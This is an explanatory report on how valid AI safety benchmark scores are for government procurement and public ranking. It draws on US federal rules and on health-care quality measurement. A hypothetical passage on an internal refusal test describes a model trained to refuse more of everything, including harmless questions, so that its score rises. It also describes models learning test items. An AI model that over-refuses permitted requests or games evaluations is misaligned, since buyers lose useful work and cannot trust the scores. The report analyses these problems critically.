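# When AI safety scores are valid enough for procurement and public comparison

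## What AI safety scores are and how buyers use them

An AI safety score is a number, grade or rank that its publisher presents as a measure of how safe an AI model, system or developer is. Most such scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that an evaluator puts to many models in the same way. Leaderboards rank models by their benchmark results. Some organisations instead have a panel of experts grade the companies that build the models. "Safe" can mean many things, including refusing to help with a weapon, keeping private data private, and answering a person in distress without making matters worse.

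Developers use these scores to find faults in their own models (which measurement specialists call formative use), while buyers and the public use them to choose between models (summative use). A score that works well for the first purpose may still be too weak for the second. A hospital or ministry that wants a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text in reply to a prompt, seldom has staff who could test a dozen candidates, so a ready-made score is tempting. Microsoft already publishes a safety leaderboard for models that it offers to customers.

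### From test question to rank

A benchmark is a set of test questions or prompts, called items. A safety item may be a direct request for something harmful, such as a recipe for a poison, or it may be harder to classify. DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI and a US government testing centre, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and Scale has since tested about 30 leading models on them.

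The evaluator sends each item to the model and records the response. The result depends partly on what instructions come before the item, how much randomness the evaluator allows in the model's output, and whether the model gets one try or several. A judge then marks the response, and this can be a person, a simple program that, for example, searches for refusal phrases, or a second language model with written marking instructions. In the simplest scheme, a safe response earns 1, an unsafe response earns 0, and the score is the average of the marks. A model that responds safely to 372 of 400 items scores 93%.

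A publisher who wants a single figure for overall safety has to combine several benchmarks into a composite score and decide how much weight to give each one. The weights can change which model ranks first. In a hypothetical comparison of two models, one benchmark has 400 harmful requests and the other has 100 attempts to extract private data. If every item counts equally, the first benchmark has four times the weight of the second, which favors the model that handles harmful requests better. Giving the two benchmarks equal weight could put the other model first.

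| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (400 items) | 372 (93%) | 352 (88%) |
| Safe responses to privacy attacks (100 items) | 81 (81%) | 90 (90%) |
| Average of the two percentages | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Safe responses as a share of all 500 items | 90.6% | 88.4% |

Model B ranks higher if each benchmark counts equally, and Model A ranks higher if each item does. Both rules are defensible, but a buyer who sees only the final rank cannot tell which rule the publisher used or that the models have different weaknesses.

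Some results also can't be easily ranked from less safe to more safe. On DualChem, Scale found that models were generally about 50% accurate and the best about 67%, and that they mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. High accuracy is useful to a working chemist, but it could also help a novice do harm, so someone has to decide whether a higher score counts as more or less safe before ranking models by it.

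Validity, reliability and bias describe what can go right or wrong with a score, and a driving test illustrates all three. The test is valid if it measures safe driving rather than, for example, skill at parking in an empty yard. It is reliable if its results reflect real differences between learners, so that the better driver would probably score higher on another day too. It is biased if something in the procedure consistently pushes results in one direction, as when one driving school's pupils have practised on the exact test route.

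### Models, systems and companies

A model score describes how the trained model responds on its own when an evaluator queries it directly. A buyer's staff or customers almost always use a deployed system, which combines the model with standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and often tools such as web search or file access. Each of these can change the result. A filter may stop a harmful answer that the model alone would have given, while a tool for sending email creates ways of doing harm that a question-and-answer benchmark does not test.

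The gap between model and system matters in government purchasing because agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets agencies ask vendors that did not develop the model what classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters they have added. It also warns that sellers further from the original developer will generally have less information to give. A reseller may therefore pass on the developer's model score in good faith, even though nobody has scored the system being sold.

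Company scores are based on graders' judgement of a developer's policies, testing practices and public commitments. A buyer can learn something from them about how a supplier is likely to react when a fault is found, but little about how any one product responds, since the same company may sell several models with different safeguards.

### Where a score enters a purchase

Buyers first use scores to make a shortlist, relying on a ranking to cut dozens of models to a handful. Mistakes at this stage tend to stay hidden because nobody later tests the models that were dropped. US federal agencies can do some of their shortlisting on USAi, a platform that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, launched in August 2025. Agencies test models there, then use GSA's discount agreements to get access to the one they pick, as FedScoop's *GSA touts federal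 AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* describes.

Buyers can also set a minimum score and exclude every offer below it. Precision near the minimum is then very important. If the minimum is 90%, a model that scores 89.9% is excluded and one that scores 90.1% remains eligible, even if they differ by only one test item.

In a tender scored by points, the safety score counts alongside price and quality. If safety carries 20 points out of 100 and the buyer awards them in proportion to a benchmark percentage, a lead of five percentage points on the benchmark is worth one point, which is enough to decide a close contest. A footnote to OMB's memo would allow this, since it lets agencies use vendors' disclosures more broadly in judging offers, provided that the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors.

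After the award, a score can become a condition of the contract. A GSA clause for AI purchases, effective October 19, 2026, lets the government run automated assessments of a vendor's LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Under the June draft of the clause, the government had to disclose its benchmarks to the contractor only when it cited biased AI as the ground for an adverse action, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Keeping benchmarks secret makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to the test, but also harder for the vendor to judge the quality of the test.

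The last point comes when the model changes, because a score applies only to the version the evaluator tested, and vendors often replace versions. According to Will, the GSA clause requires a contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance. The vendor therefore has to notice the change and decide whether it is material. Agencies on USAi can also check for themselves by rerunning evaluations on the platform as often as they like. But GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency didn't recommend a specific frequency, and that general guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood the particular use.

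### What federal agencies can ask of vendors

OMB issued its memo, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, to carry out a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI". The memo applies to any LLM that a federal agency procures, except for national security systems, and expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies must make sure that the models they buy comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles": truth-seeking, which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. These principles cover a narrower subject than safety.

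For this purpose OMB requires agencies to request four things in every solicitation for an LLM:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, meaning a document that summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- resources for end users, such as tutorials
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles

Developers often include benchmark scores in the second of these, their cards. If an agency needs more because of how it plans to use the model, it may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations. It may also ask for benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, including comparisons between ambiguous and straightforward questions. Agencies can also ask about the outputs that filters restrict and the vendor's use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) to guard against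 bias. OMB tells agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. The Department of Energy has since issued *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) on the subject to its contracting officers.

This gives agencies little basis for comparing models on safety. OMB names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, so two vendors can answer the same request with results from different tests. Under M-26-04, an agency will see scores for refusing dangerous requests if the developer included them on the card, but OMB does not list them among the evaluations for further requests.

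An earlier memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), gives agencies more responsibility for testing. It requires them to test proposed systems, to the greatest extent practicable, while they evaluate offers. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not be able to see this data, and it should resemble the data of actual use as closely as possible. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor the work closely and demand results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Such testing is a much better basis for a purchase than a figure on a model card, but it requires people who know how to build a test.

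### The GSA and CAISI partnership

GSA has turned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for some of that knowledge. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced the agreement on March 18, 2026. CAISI stood for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute. The center, which worked with Scale on DualChem, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

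Under the agreement, CAISI helps GSA develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in the real workflows of USAi users. GSA said CAISI would also help it select and interpret benchmarks, and that the two would produce evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. It is less clear how GSA scores models now. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a spokesman did not respond to questions about its current evaluation practices, its rubric and any plans to publish the assessments.

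Many purchases will depend on the quality of this work. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. The platform began charging fees in September. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA's AI architecture lead, Ryan Palmer, justifies the fees by saying that the platform handles acquisition and testing so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key". Central testing saves each agency from repeating the same work, but one badly chosen benchmark could mislead dozens of buyers at once.

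Most other guidance on evaluation addresses the people who run tests. NIST asked for comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but hoped it would also inform procurement. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Outside the United States, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, explicitly leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results, the two things a buyer with a safety score would most want explained.

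### How well agencies can judge vendors

The best public evidence on buyers is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth, with 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It cautions that the sample does not generalise to the whole government. The contracts also predate both OMB memos, so they cannot show how the present rules work, and many concern computer vision and other tools rather than chatbots.

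Officials at all five agencies nevertheless said they had limited access to data scientists, software engineers and other specialists, some of whom they considered critical for defining requirements and evaluating proposals. Staff on a Department of Veterans Affairs project that automates parts of benefits claims said they had struggled to set effective evaluation factors for choosing a vendor because they lacked the expertise. A published score looks most attractive at this stage, but an agency that cannot write its own evaluation factors will have trouble telling whether someone else's benchmark suits its purpose.

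All five agencies also had difficulty with testing. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Contracts can also limit testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool for drafting disaster plans because a new contract would have taken too long, then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

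Some programmes had gathered their own evidence. The Maven project, which uses AI to analyse military imagery, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA officials said they were testing the performance of the leading models on USAi over time, partly to see whether new versions justified their often much higher prices.

Agencies mostly did not share what they learned this way. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record that other users of the contract could consult. GAO recommended that four of the agencies systematically collect and share such lessons, and all four agreed. None of the recommendations covers how to judge a vendor's test scores.

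## Formative and summative uses of a quality indicator

People in health care have had to judge published scores for decades. Governments, insurers and patients compare hospitals by quality indicators, such as the death rate after heart surgery or the share of patients who receive antibiotics on time. The distinction between formative and summative use came to health care from education.

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms "formative" and "summative" in "The methodology of evaluation", his chapter in *Perspectives of curriculum evaluation* (1967), by Tyler, Gagné and Scriven. He distinguished the goal of evaluation, which is always to find out how good something is, from its roles. Evaluation has a formative role when it helps developers improve a curriculum, and a summative role when it helps a school decide whether to adopt the finished product.

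Health researchers took over the distinction. *The use of evaluation methods for the overall assessment of health policy* places formative evaluation in the development and early running of a programme, and summative evaluation after the programme is well established. That is the typical order, but a company can still look for faults in a product it has sold for years, and a buyer can reject one that is still in trials. Who acts on the result, and how, matters more than the date. (Statisticians also speak of "formative indicators" in an unrelated sense, which belongs with construct validity.)

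Doctors monitored the results of their own treatments long before governments did. According to *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services*, reforms since about 2000 have linked quality measures to payment and outside accountability, often ignoring this older, internal purpose. *Comparative indicators for cancer network management in England* summarises work by Lilford and colleagues, who found that the link between the quality of clinical care and patients' outcomes was often weak or absent. They concluded that outsiders should not judge hospitals by comparing outcomes and clinical services should monitor themselves instead.

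### Tin openers and dials

*Getting the measure of quality* (Raleigh and Foot, 2010), a report for the British health think tank the King's Fund, describes the two uses with metaphors it traces to Carter and colleagues (1992). An indicator used for improvement is a "tin opener" that prompts staff to investigate. If a ward's infection rate doubles, they look at the cases and may find an outbreak or a new nurse who records infections more carefully. An indicator used for judgement is a "dial", like a speedometer. People act directly on the number, so it has to be right.

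Raleigh and Foot set out the differences in a table that draws on work by Freeman (2002). In slightly different words, it runs as follows:

| | Indicator for judgement | Indicator for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Only one reasonable reading | Several readings possible |
| Attribution | Clear who is responsible for the result | Some doubt acceptable |
| Status | Settles whether quality is good | Flags possible problems |
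| Data quality | Good | Can be poor |
| Risk adjustment | Good | Can be partial |
| Statistical reliability | Necessary | Desirable |
| Comparison | Between organisations at one time | Over time |
| Context | The number stands alone | Users can allow for circumstances |
| Consequences | Reward or punishment | Learning and changes in practice |
| Audience | Outsiders and the public | Mainly insiders |
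| Unintended side effects | Higher risk | Lower risk |

An indicator used for judgement needs a single clear interpretation because its reader usually has no other information. Hospital staff can check the records to see whether a rise in reported infections reflects dirtier wards or better reporting, but a patient reading a league table can't.

It also has to be clear who is responsible for the result. Birkmeyer, Kerr and Dimick (2006), in *Improving the Quality of Quality Measurement*, a paper for the US National Academies, give the example of cholesterol treatment. A doctor may prescribe the right drug to a patient who cannot afford it or chooses not to take it. In a study by Kerr and colleagues, 27% of patients appeared to have received substandard care when the researchers looked only at cholesterol control, but only 13% did when they considered whether the doctor had responded properly.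 A clinic can start from the 27% figure, since all those patients still have a problem it might help with. An insurer that used that figure to set doctors' pay would blame them for about twice as many failures as it would if it used the fairer measure.

Poor data do less damage when a hospital compares itself with its own past. If its staff undercount complications by the same proportion every year, the trend will still be visible. But if one hospital undercounts and its neighbour doesn't, a comparison between them will favour the one that undercounts.

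Risk adjustment means correcting for how ill the patients were to begin with. Birkmeyer and colleagues cite an estimate for two equally good hospitals, one that receives a quarter of its intensive care patients by transfer and one that receives none. Even after full adjustment, the first would appear to have 14 excess deaths per 1,000 admissions. In other cases, adjustment matters less. The same paper reports that adjusted and unadjusted death rates for coronary bypass surgery in New York State were nearly identical in most years. Anyone who publishes a comparison has to find out which situation applies.

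Hospitals often treat too few patients of a given kind for a quality indicator to be statistically reliable. Dimick and colleagues studied seven surgical procedures, and for six of them very few US hospitals had enough cases to rule out a death rate twice the national average. Much weaker evidence can be enough for internal purposes. Jencks (1995), in *Measuring Quality of Care Under Medicare and Medicaid*, writes that a manager who waited for statistical significance before investigating a possible outbreak of infection would deserve censure.

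The side effects come from rewards and penalties. Birkmeyer and colleagues warn that doctors may avoid the sickest patients to protect their scores, or give frail elderly people four blood-pressure drugs to reach a target. Either practice can improve the score while leaving some patients worse off.

Most of these requirements become stricter because mistakes do more harm and are harder to notice. A team that investigates a false alarm loses a few hours and learns that it was false, but an insurer that acts on the same alarm may never find out, and the hospital suffers the consequences. Once money or reputation depends on the number, those being measured also have a reason to game it. An indicator that worked well inside a hospital can therefore become less accurate when outsiders start to use it, even if its definition stays the same.

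### Evidence for each intended use

Jencks worked for the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the agency then responsible for the US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. HCFA validated its indicators differently for four uses: improvement projects, inspections of institutions such as nursing homes, public report cards, and tracking national trends.

Some requirements were the same for all four. HCFA reviewed the scientific evidence behind every indicator and consulted professional and industry groups about it. HCFA was right to do this for indicators meant for internal use also because, as Birkmeyer and colleagues point out, a bad measure takes staff time away from more productive work even when no outsider sees it.

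The requirements differed most on reliability. An improvement project needed only agreement among the people extracting data from medical records. Inspections required moderate comparability and precision among institutions, and report cards required high levels of both. For national trends, HCFA had to make sure that changes in record-keeping did not cause the apparent change in care. Checks against clinical evidence also became stricter. An indicator for improvement had to agree with the medical records, and one for inspections had to agree with the inspectors' findings. A report card had to pass both checks and also help consumers make decisions.

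Jencks explains that an indicator for improvement needs only to rise and fall with quality, not to rank hospitals correctly. HCFA therefore saved money on its improvement work by using samples too small to give precise figures for individual providers. Because those figures were imprecise and the law limited their release, HCFA did not plan to publish them by provider.

### Choosing as a form of judgement

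These stricter standards concern buyers as well as the regulators and insurers who can fine a hospital or cut its income. *Guidance for Evaluating Usability and Use of Performance Measures* (2012), from the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health care performance, defines accountability applications as uses of results about identifiable organisations to make judgements and decisions. Its examples are reward, recognition, punishment, payment and selection. Selection includes a patient choosing a surgeon and an employer choosing a health plan to offer its staff. On this definition, a ministry that uses safety scores to draw up a shortlist of AI models is making summative use of them, even if the vendors never hear about the shortlist.

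Birkmeyer and colleagues say a quality measure is good enough if acting on it should do more good than harm overall. They set no single threshold, because the right measure depends on whether the purpose is improvement or "selective referral", which means steering patients to better hospitals. The share of surgical patients who receive antibiotics properly is a good measure for improvement, since surgeons can change it and infections fall when they do. It is of little use for choosing where to have an operation, because surgeons who do well on antibiotics may not do better on more important outcomes such as survival.

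The reverse is true for pancreatic cancer surgery. Patients can markedly improve their odds of survival by choosing a hospital that does many of these operations or has a low death rate for them. Neither figure helps a hospital improve much, because it can't easily get more patients and its own death rate is too unstable to show whether a change in practice worked. A good measure for selection is therefore not always an improvement measure that has passed extra checks.

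Krumholz and colleagues examined the star ratings that the company Healthgrades gave hospitals for treating heart attacks. After risk adjustment, mortality was 16% at five-star hospitals and 22% at one-star hospitals, but the difference was statistically significant in only 3% of comparisons between individual five-star and one-star hospitals. Despite this imprecision, a patient who knows nothing else should still prefer a five-star hospital. A one-star hospital, however, could fairly object to its rating, because it might be as good as many of the hospitals ranked above it.

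Public buyers have to take both views seriously because they want the best odds of a safe product, as the patient does, but also owe vendors a fair competition. Broad tiers may be accurate enough to improve those odds but too crude to justify excluding a particular model. Birkmeyer and colleagues leave open whether measures that determine pay should meet a higher or lower standard than measures for local improvement, since there was little evidence on the benefits or harms of tying payment to measures.

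Designers of indicators often pay little attention to purpose. *What makes a good quality indicator set?* (Schang, Blotenberg and Boywitt, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of that question in health care. Only 16 of the studies (26%) called for designers to consider the purpose of the assessment when developing a set.

### From test responses to a purchase

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Anyone who calls a test valid must therefore say what it is valid for. A textbook from Lumen Learning gives the example of a fractions test for children who have recently immigrated. A low score may reflect poor English, so a teacher cannot interpret it in the same way as a low score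 from a native speaker.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned the principle into a procedure called argument-based validation. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down each inference that leads from the test responses to the decision, along with its assumptions. They then look for evidence on each assumption, especially the doubtful ones. Strong evidence for one inference doesn't make up for the failure of another.

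Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI benchmarks in *Validating Claims About AI*. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly 65% of the time. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general would need more evidence, including other subjects and open-ended questions. A high score gives little support to a claim about general reasoning ability. The validity of the same score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

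A buyer who relies on a safety score makes four inferences, and each depends on at least one of the conditions that a summative score must meet.

| Inference | What the buyer assumes | Condition that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| From the recorded responses to the model's general score | The model would score about the same on other similar items and on another run, and the judge marked its responses correctly | Statistical reliability; freedom from measurement bias |
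| From the score to the attribute | Models with higher scores really have more of the attribute, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests | Construct validity |
| From the attribute to behaviour in the buyer's setting | The items cover the harms that could occur there, in sensible proportions | Content validity |
| From that behaviour to the purchase | The comparison includes the right models, versions and results, so the apparent winner is really the better choice | Freedom from selection bias |

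Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and a vendor offers a model that refused 95% of harmful requests on a benchmark. If most of the benchmark's items ask for help with weapons or hacking, the third inference fails, because the hospital is mainly worried that the chatbot will tell a patient the wrong dose. It fails even if the benchmark has many items, the marking is accurate and the score measures refusal well. Adding more items of the same kind would make the score more precise but no more relevant to the hospital.

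The conditions also overlap more than a table can show. For example, a vendor that reports only its best run out of ten weakens the first inference through selection bias. Content validity only partly supports the third inference, because even well-chosen items may miss the effect of the buyer's own filters and system prompt, so the buyer has to test the system as it will run. A safety score alone cannot settle the final decision, because price and usefulness also matter.

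A developer looking for faults does not need to estimate the model's general score or compare the model with a rival. If one response contains instructions for making a poison, the developer can read it, see the problem and fix it. If the judge marked a harmless response as unsafe, reading the response will usually reveal that error.

### The Patient Safety Indicators

The Patient Safety Indicators of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) moved from formative to summative use. They use the billing codes hospitals submit for payment to flag events such as respiratory failure after an operation. Bradford Winters, a doctor at Johns Hopkins Medicine, says in Relias Media's *Usefulness of Quality Measures Questioned, May Be Misleading* (2016) that hospitals were originally meant to use them internally. An unusually high count would prompt staff to look for a problem. AHRQ notes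 in its advice on consumer reports, *What Health Care Quality Measures Will You Report?*, that most quality measures serve organisations that want to find and fix specific problems, and are usually too specific and clinical for consumers.

The indicators later became part of the formulas for denying payment to hospitals and of public ratings, including those of *U.S. News and World Report*. Winters and colleagues then examined AHRQ's indicators and a related set of federal measures of hospital-acquired conditions, 21 measures in all. Only one met their 80% threshold for validity, which they based on research into how confident doctors need to be before they make a clinical decision.

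A measure may fall short of the threshold because it is wrong too often or because too few studies exist to tell, so the result doesn't prove that the other 20 measures are worthless. They may be adequate for their original purpose. If a hospital's billing codes flag 50 cases and only 30 are real, staff who review the charts can discard the 20 false ones and learn from the rest. A payment formula that counts all 50 penalises the hospital for 20 events that did not happen.

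Thomas Feeley of the MD Anderson Cancer Center told Relias Media how such errors arise. Doctors there often keep patients on a ventilator after cancer surgery as a precaution. Other doctors in intensive care may then record "postoperative respiratory failure" because that wording brings the best reimbursement. The resulting code triggers a safety indicator, although the patient received careful treatment. MD Anderson assigned staff to review flagged cases, which Feeley calls a waste of money but necessary for accurate figures. Donald Fry, of a health care analytics company, adds that a hospital that gets better at detecting and reporting its own problems can harm its reputation and income.

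These critics have a stake in the scores. *U.S. News* ranked MD Anderson first for adult cancer care but gave it two out of five for patient safety, and Johns Hopkins one out of five. Still, others can check their account of the billing codes against the records, and it explains why hospitals of similar quality could receive different scores.

Other indicators have moved in the same direction. Jencks wrote in 1995 that HCFA would at first use its nursing home indicators to decide which homes to inspect more closely. According to *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, a systematic review, expert panels revised a first draft into 175 indicators. The designers then cut these to 24, dropping some after testing their validity, feasibility and usefulness and others because the available data could not supply them. They meant the indicators to flag potentially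 poor care. The government later published nursing homes' results on its Nursing Home Compare website. The designers had done a good deal of validation, but indicators used to target inspections still need more evidence behind them before families use them to choose a home.

England's Department of Health maintained that its Indicators for Quality Improvement, which numbered about 200, were not performance measures, but Raleigh and Foot point out that the department also intended them to support patients' choices and a payment scheme. After an investigation into failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, the department published hospital death ratios on a public website, although most professionals regarded such figures as screening tools. Raleigh and Foot nevertheless thought that withholding mortality statistics from the public was no longer tenable.

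### An internal refusal test in a sales comparison

The same drift could happen at a hypothetical AI developer whose safety team keeps a set of 300 harmful requests that earlier versions of its model wrongly answered. The team tests every new version on the set and trains the model on the failures. A simple program searches the responses for refusal phrases. The latest version refuses 288 of the 300 requests, or 96%. The sales team then gives the same requests to a rival's model, which refuses 267, and prints "96% against 89%" in a brochure.

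Inside the company, the test works well as a tin opener. If the next version scores 91%, the safety team can read the 27 failed responses and see what went wrong. The brochure uses the score as a dial, a direct measure of quality, and for that use the test has problems on most rows of the King's Fund table.

The gap reported in the brochure could have several causes. The developer's model may be safer, or it may have learned these particular items during training, which the rival's model had no chance to do. If the developer ran its own model behind a filter and the rival's without one, it is also uncertain whether the gap comes from the model or the filter. The data may also be inaccurate, since a program that recognises the developer's usual refusal phrases can miss a refusal that the rival's model words differently. The closest equivalent of risk adjustment would be to test both models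 under the same conditions, on items of comparable difficulty that neither had seen.

With 300 items, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as seven percentage points between equally good models. A buyer who checks only for statistical significance would therefore accept the comparison, although the gap might reflect little more than practice and marking.

Publishing the figure also gives the safety team a commercial reason to keep the score high and to avoid adding difficult items. Because the set contains only harmful requests, the easiest way to raise the score is to make the model refuse more of everything, including harmless questions. The buyer would not see this over-refusal in the brochure, and its staff would discover it after the purchase.

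### One score for both uses

There are good arguments for letting one score serve both developers and buyers. Raleigh and Foot say that the two uses are not mutually exclusive and that most health systems need some combination of them. The National Quality Forum goes further and considers a measure for endorsement only if it is intended for both accountability and improvement. It expects at least one accountability application within three years of endorsement and public reporting within six. The Forum wants each measure to influence care as much as possible. Jencks adds that using the same data in daily work has a practical advantage, because people tend to record data unreliably if they never use them.

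Jencks also describes how publication can hinder improvement, because hospitals become defensive when outsiders compare them, just when they should be looking openly for faults. Outsiders and hospital staff also need different information. A report card might give the share of heart attack patients who received a clot-dissolving drug within an hour. Staff learn more from the full spread of waiting times, which can show that nearly everyone waits too long and that a few patients are treated much faster. Similarly, an AI buyer may want a single refusal rate, while the developer needs to know which kinds of request got through.

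Using the same score for both improvement and public comparison is harder in AI than in medicine because a developer can train a model on the test. A hospital that gives antibiotics on time only to improve its figures still protects its patients from infection, but a model that has learned to refuse 300 particular requests may still answer a slightly reworded one. Developers need to see the failed items to correct the underlying faults, but once they have trained on those items, the score is no longer good evidence of how the model handles new ones.

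The more workable arrangement is to share the definition of the attribute and the marking rules but keep the items separate. Developers would practise on one set, and an independent evaluator would hold back another for comparing models. The US government similarly instructs agencies to test AI on data the vendor cannot see. The evaluator would have to keep writing new items and check that the hidden set gives stable results before buyers rely on it. *Unveiling the process behind quality indicator selection in Portuguese primary healthcare* describes a similar precaution. Portugal's health service collected new indicators at all primary care units to see how stable the results were and how they correlated with similar measures before using them to assess quality or set pay.

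## Content validity: whether the test covers the harms that matter

A safety score has content validity if its test items cover the harms that its publisher says it measures, in sensible proportions. Face validity is weaker, since a test has it if it looks suitable at first sight. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI benchmarks, draws the same distinction and bases content validity on whether the tasks represent every important aspect of the subject.

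To find out which harms a test leaves out, a buyer has to check the whole test against a list of harms. A vendor who shows the buyer ten sample items about nerve agents and stolen credit cards will easily convince them that the test is about safety, but those samples can't reveal which harms have no items.

Coverage can fail because harms are missing or because they are tested in the wrong proportions. A driving theory test with no questions on motorways leaves out a serious danger. If it has 48 questions on parking and two on motorways, it includes the danger, but a learner who gets both motorway questions wrong can still score 96%.

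### Valid indicators in an unbalanced set

Schang and colleagues start their review of health care indicators by observing that a set of indicators may not be valid as a whole even if each indicator is. In maternity care, one indicator may correctly measure whether smokers received advice on quitting, and another whether women had timely support in labour. A patient choosing a provider wants to know about maternity care as a whole. If the set has ten indicators on labour and none on care after the birth, it will mislead her even though every figure is right.

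They name three threats to an indicator set: it may omit relevant indicators, contain too many on some aspects of care, or include irrelevant ones. Of the 62 studies they reviewed, 53 (85%) addressed at least one of these threats, but only nine (15%) addressed all three. Studies most often addressed omitted indicators (71%), then irrelevant ones (50%) and disproportionate numbers on some aspects of care (31%). All the studies discussed what makes a good indicator set, so their authors had more reason than most to think about balance, and developers in general probably check it less often.

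The review also separates breadth from depth. A set has breadth if it covers every relevant area, and depth if it covers each area properly. More than half of the studies considered breadth, but only nine considered depth. An AI benchmark with one item for each of 50 harms would be broad but shallow. Its single privacy item might ask for a celebrity's home address, and the model's answer would reveal little about how it handles medical records.

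A set of measures can look varied and still leave out something important. Health researchers often sort indicators by whether they measure a provider's resources, its procedures or its patients' outcomes, and six of the studies used no other structure. Schang and colleagues warn that a set can include all three types and still measure only patient safety, leaving out whether treatment works. Similarly, an AI benchmark may look varied because it presents harmful requests as role-play, in translation and in code, even though every request is about drugs.

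### Writing a test plan

A test builder who wants good coverage first defines the domain, meaning who will use the system, for what, with which tools, and what harm could follow. The builder then writes a test plan, a table that lists the harms and gives each one a share of the items or marks. Some of the health studies planned their coverage this way, fixing the number of indicators for each area in advance. A builder who collects items first tends to get many on the harms that are easiest to write about.

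The weights should reflect how often a harm is likely to occur and how bad it would be. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) show one way to set them, using a small trial benchmark of conversations about mental health. They limited it to teenagers in the United States because risks differ between regions and age groups. They estimated how common each problem is from survey data and took its severity from a four-level clinical scale, which experts converted to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The prompts include open disclosures, hints, role-play and longer conversations in which the risk emerges gradually.

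Other experts might have chosen different numbers, but readers can see these and dispute them, which is unusual. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and that only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions.

Once the plan and a draft set of items exist, experts rate the items. In a method that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, each expert marks an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio is then

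(n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who chose "essential". The ratio runs from −1, when nobody considers the item essential, through 0, when exactly half do, to +1, when everyone does. If eight of ten experts call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

Eight "essential" votes out of ten, a ratio of 0.6, narrowly miss the usual cut-off. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how many votes an item needs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If ten experts voted by tossing coins, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5%. An item therefore needs nine votes out of ten, a ratio of 0.8. With 15 experts, a ratio of 0.6 (12 votes) is enough. On a panel of five, six or seven, all members must agree. The cut-off rules out only chance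 agreement, so an item will pass easily if the experts share the mistaken view that it is essential.

A related measure, the content validity index, is the share of experts who give an item one of the top two marks on a four-point scale of relevance. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nurse researchers calculated it for a whole test in two ways, often without saying which. Suppose ten experts rate ten items. All ten consider five of the items relevant, and nine consider the other five relevant. Averaging the index across items gives 0.95, but taking the share of items that all ten experts consider relevant gives 0.5.

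Neither measure can detect a missing harm, because experts rate only the items they are given. They could unanimously approve all hundred items in a test that covered only explosives. The builder also has to compare the items with the test plan and ask the panel what is missing.

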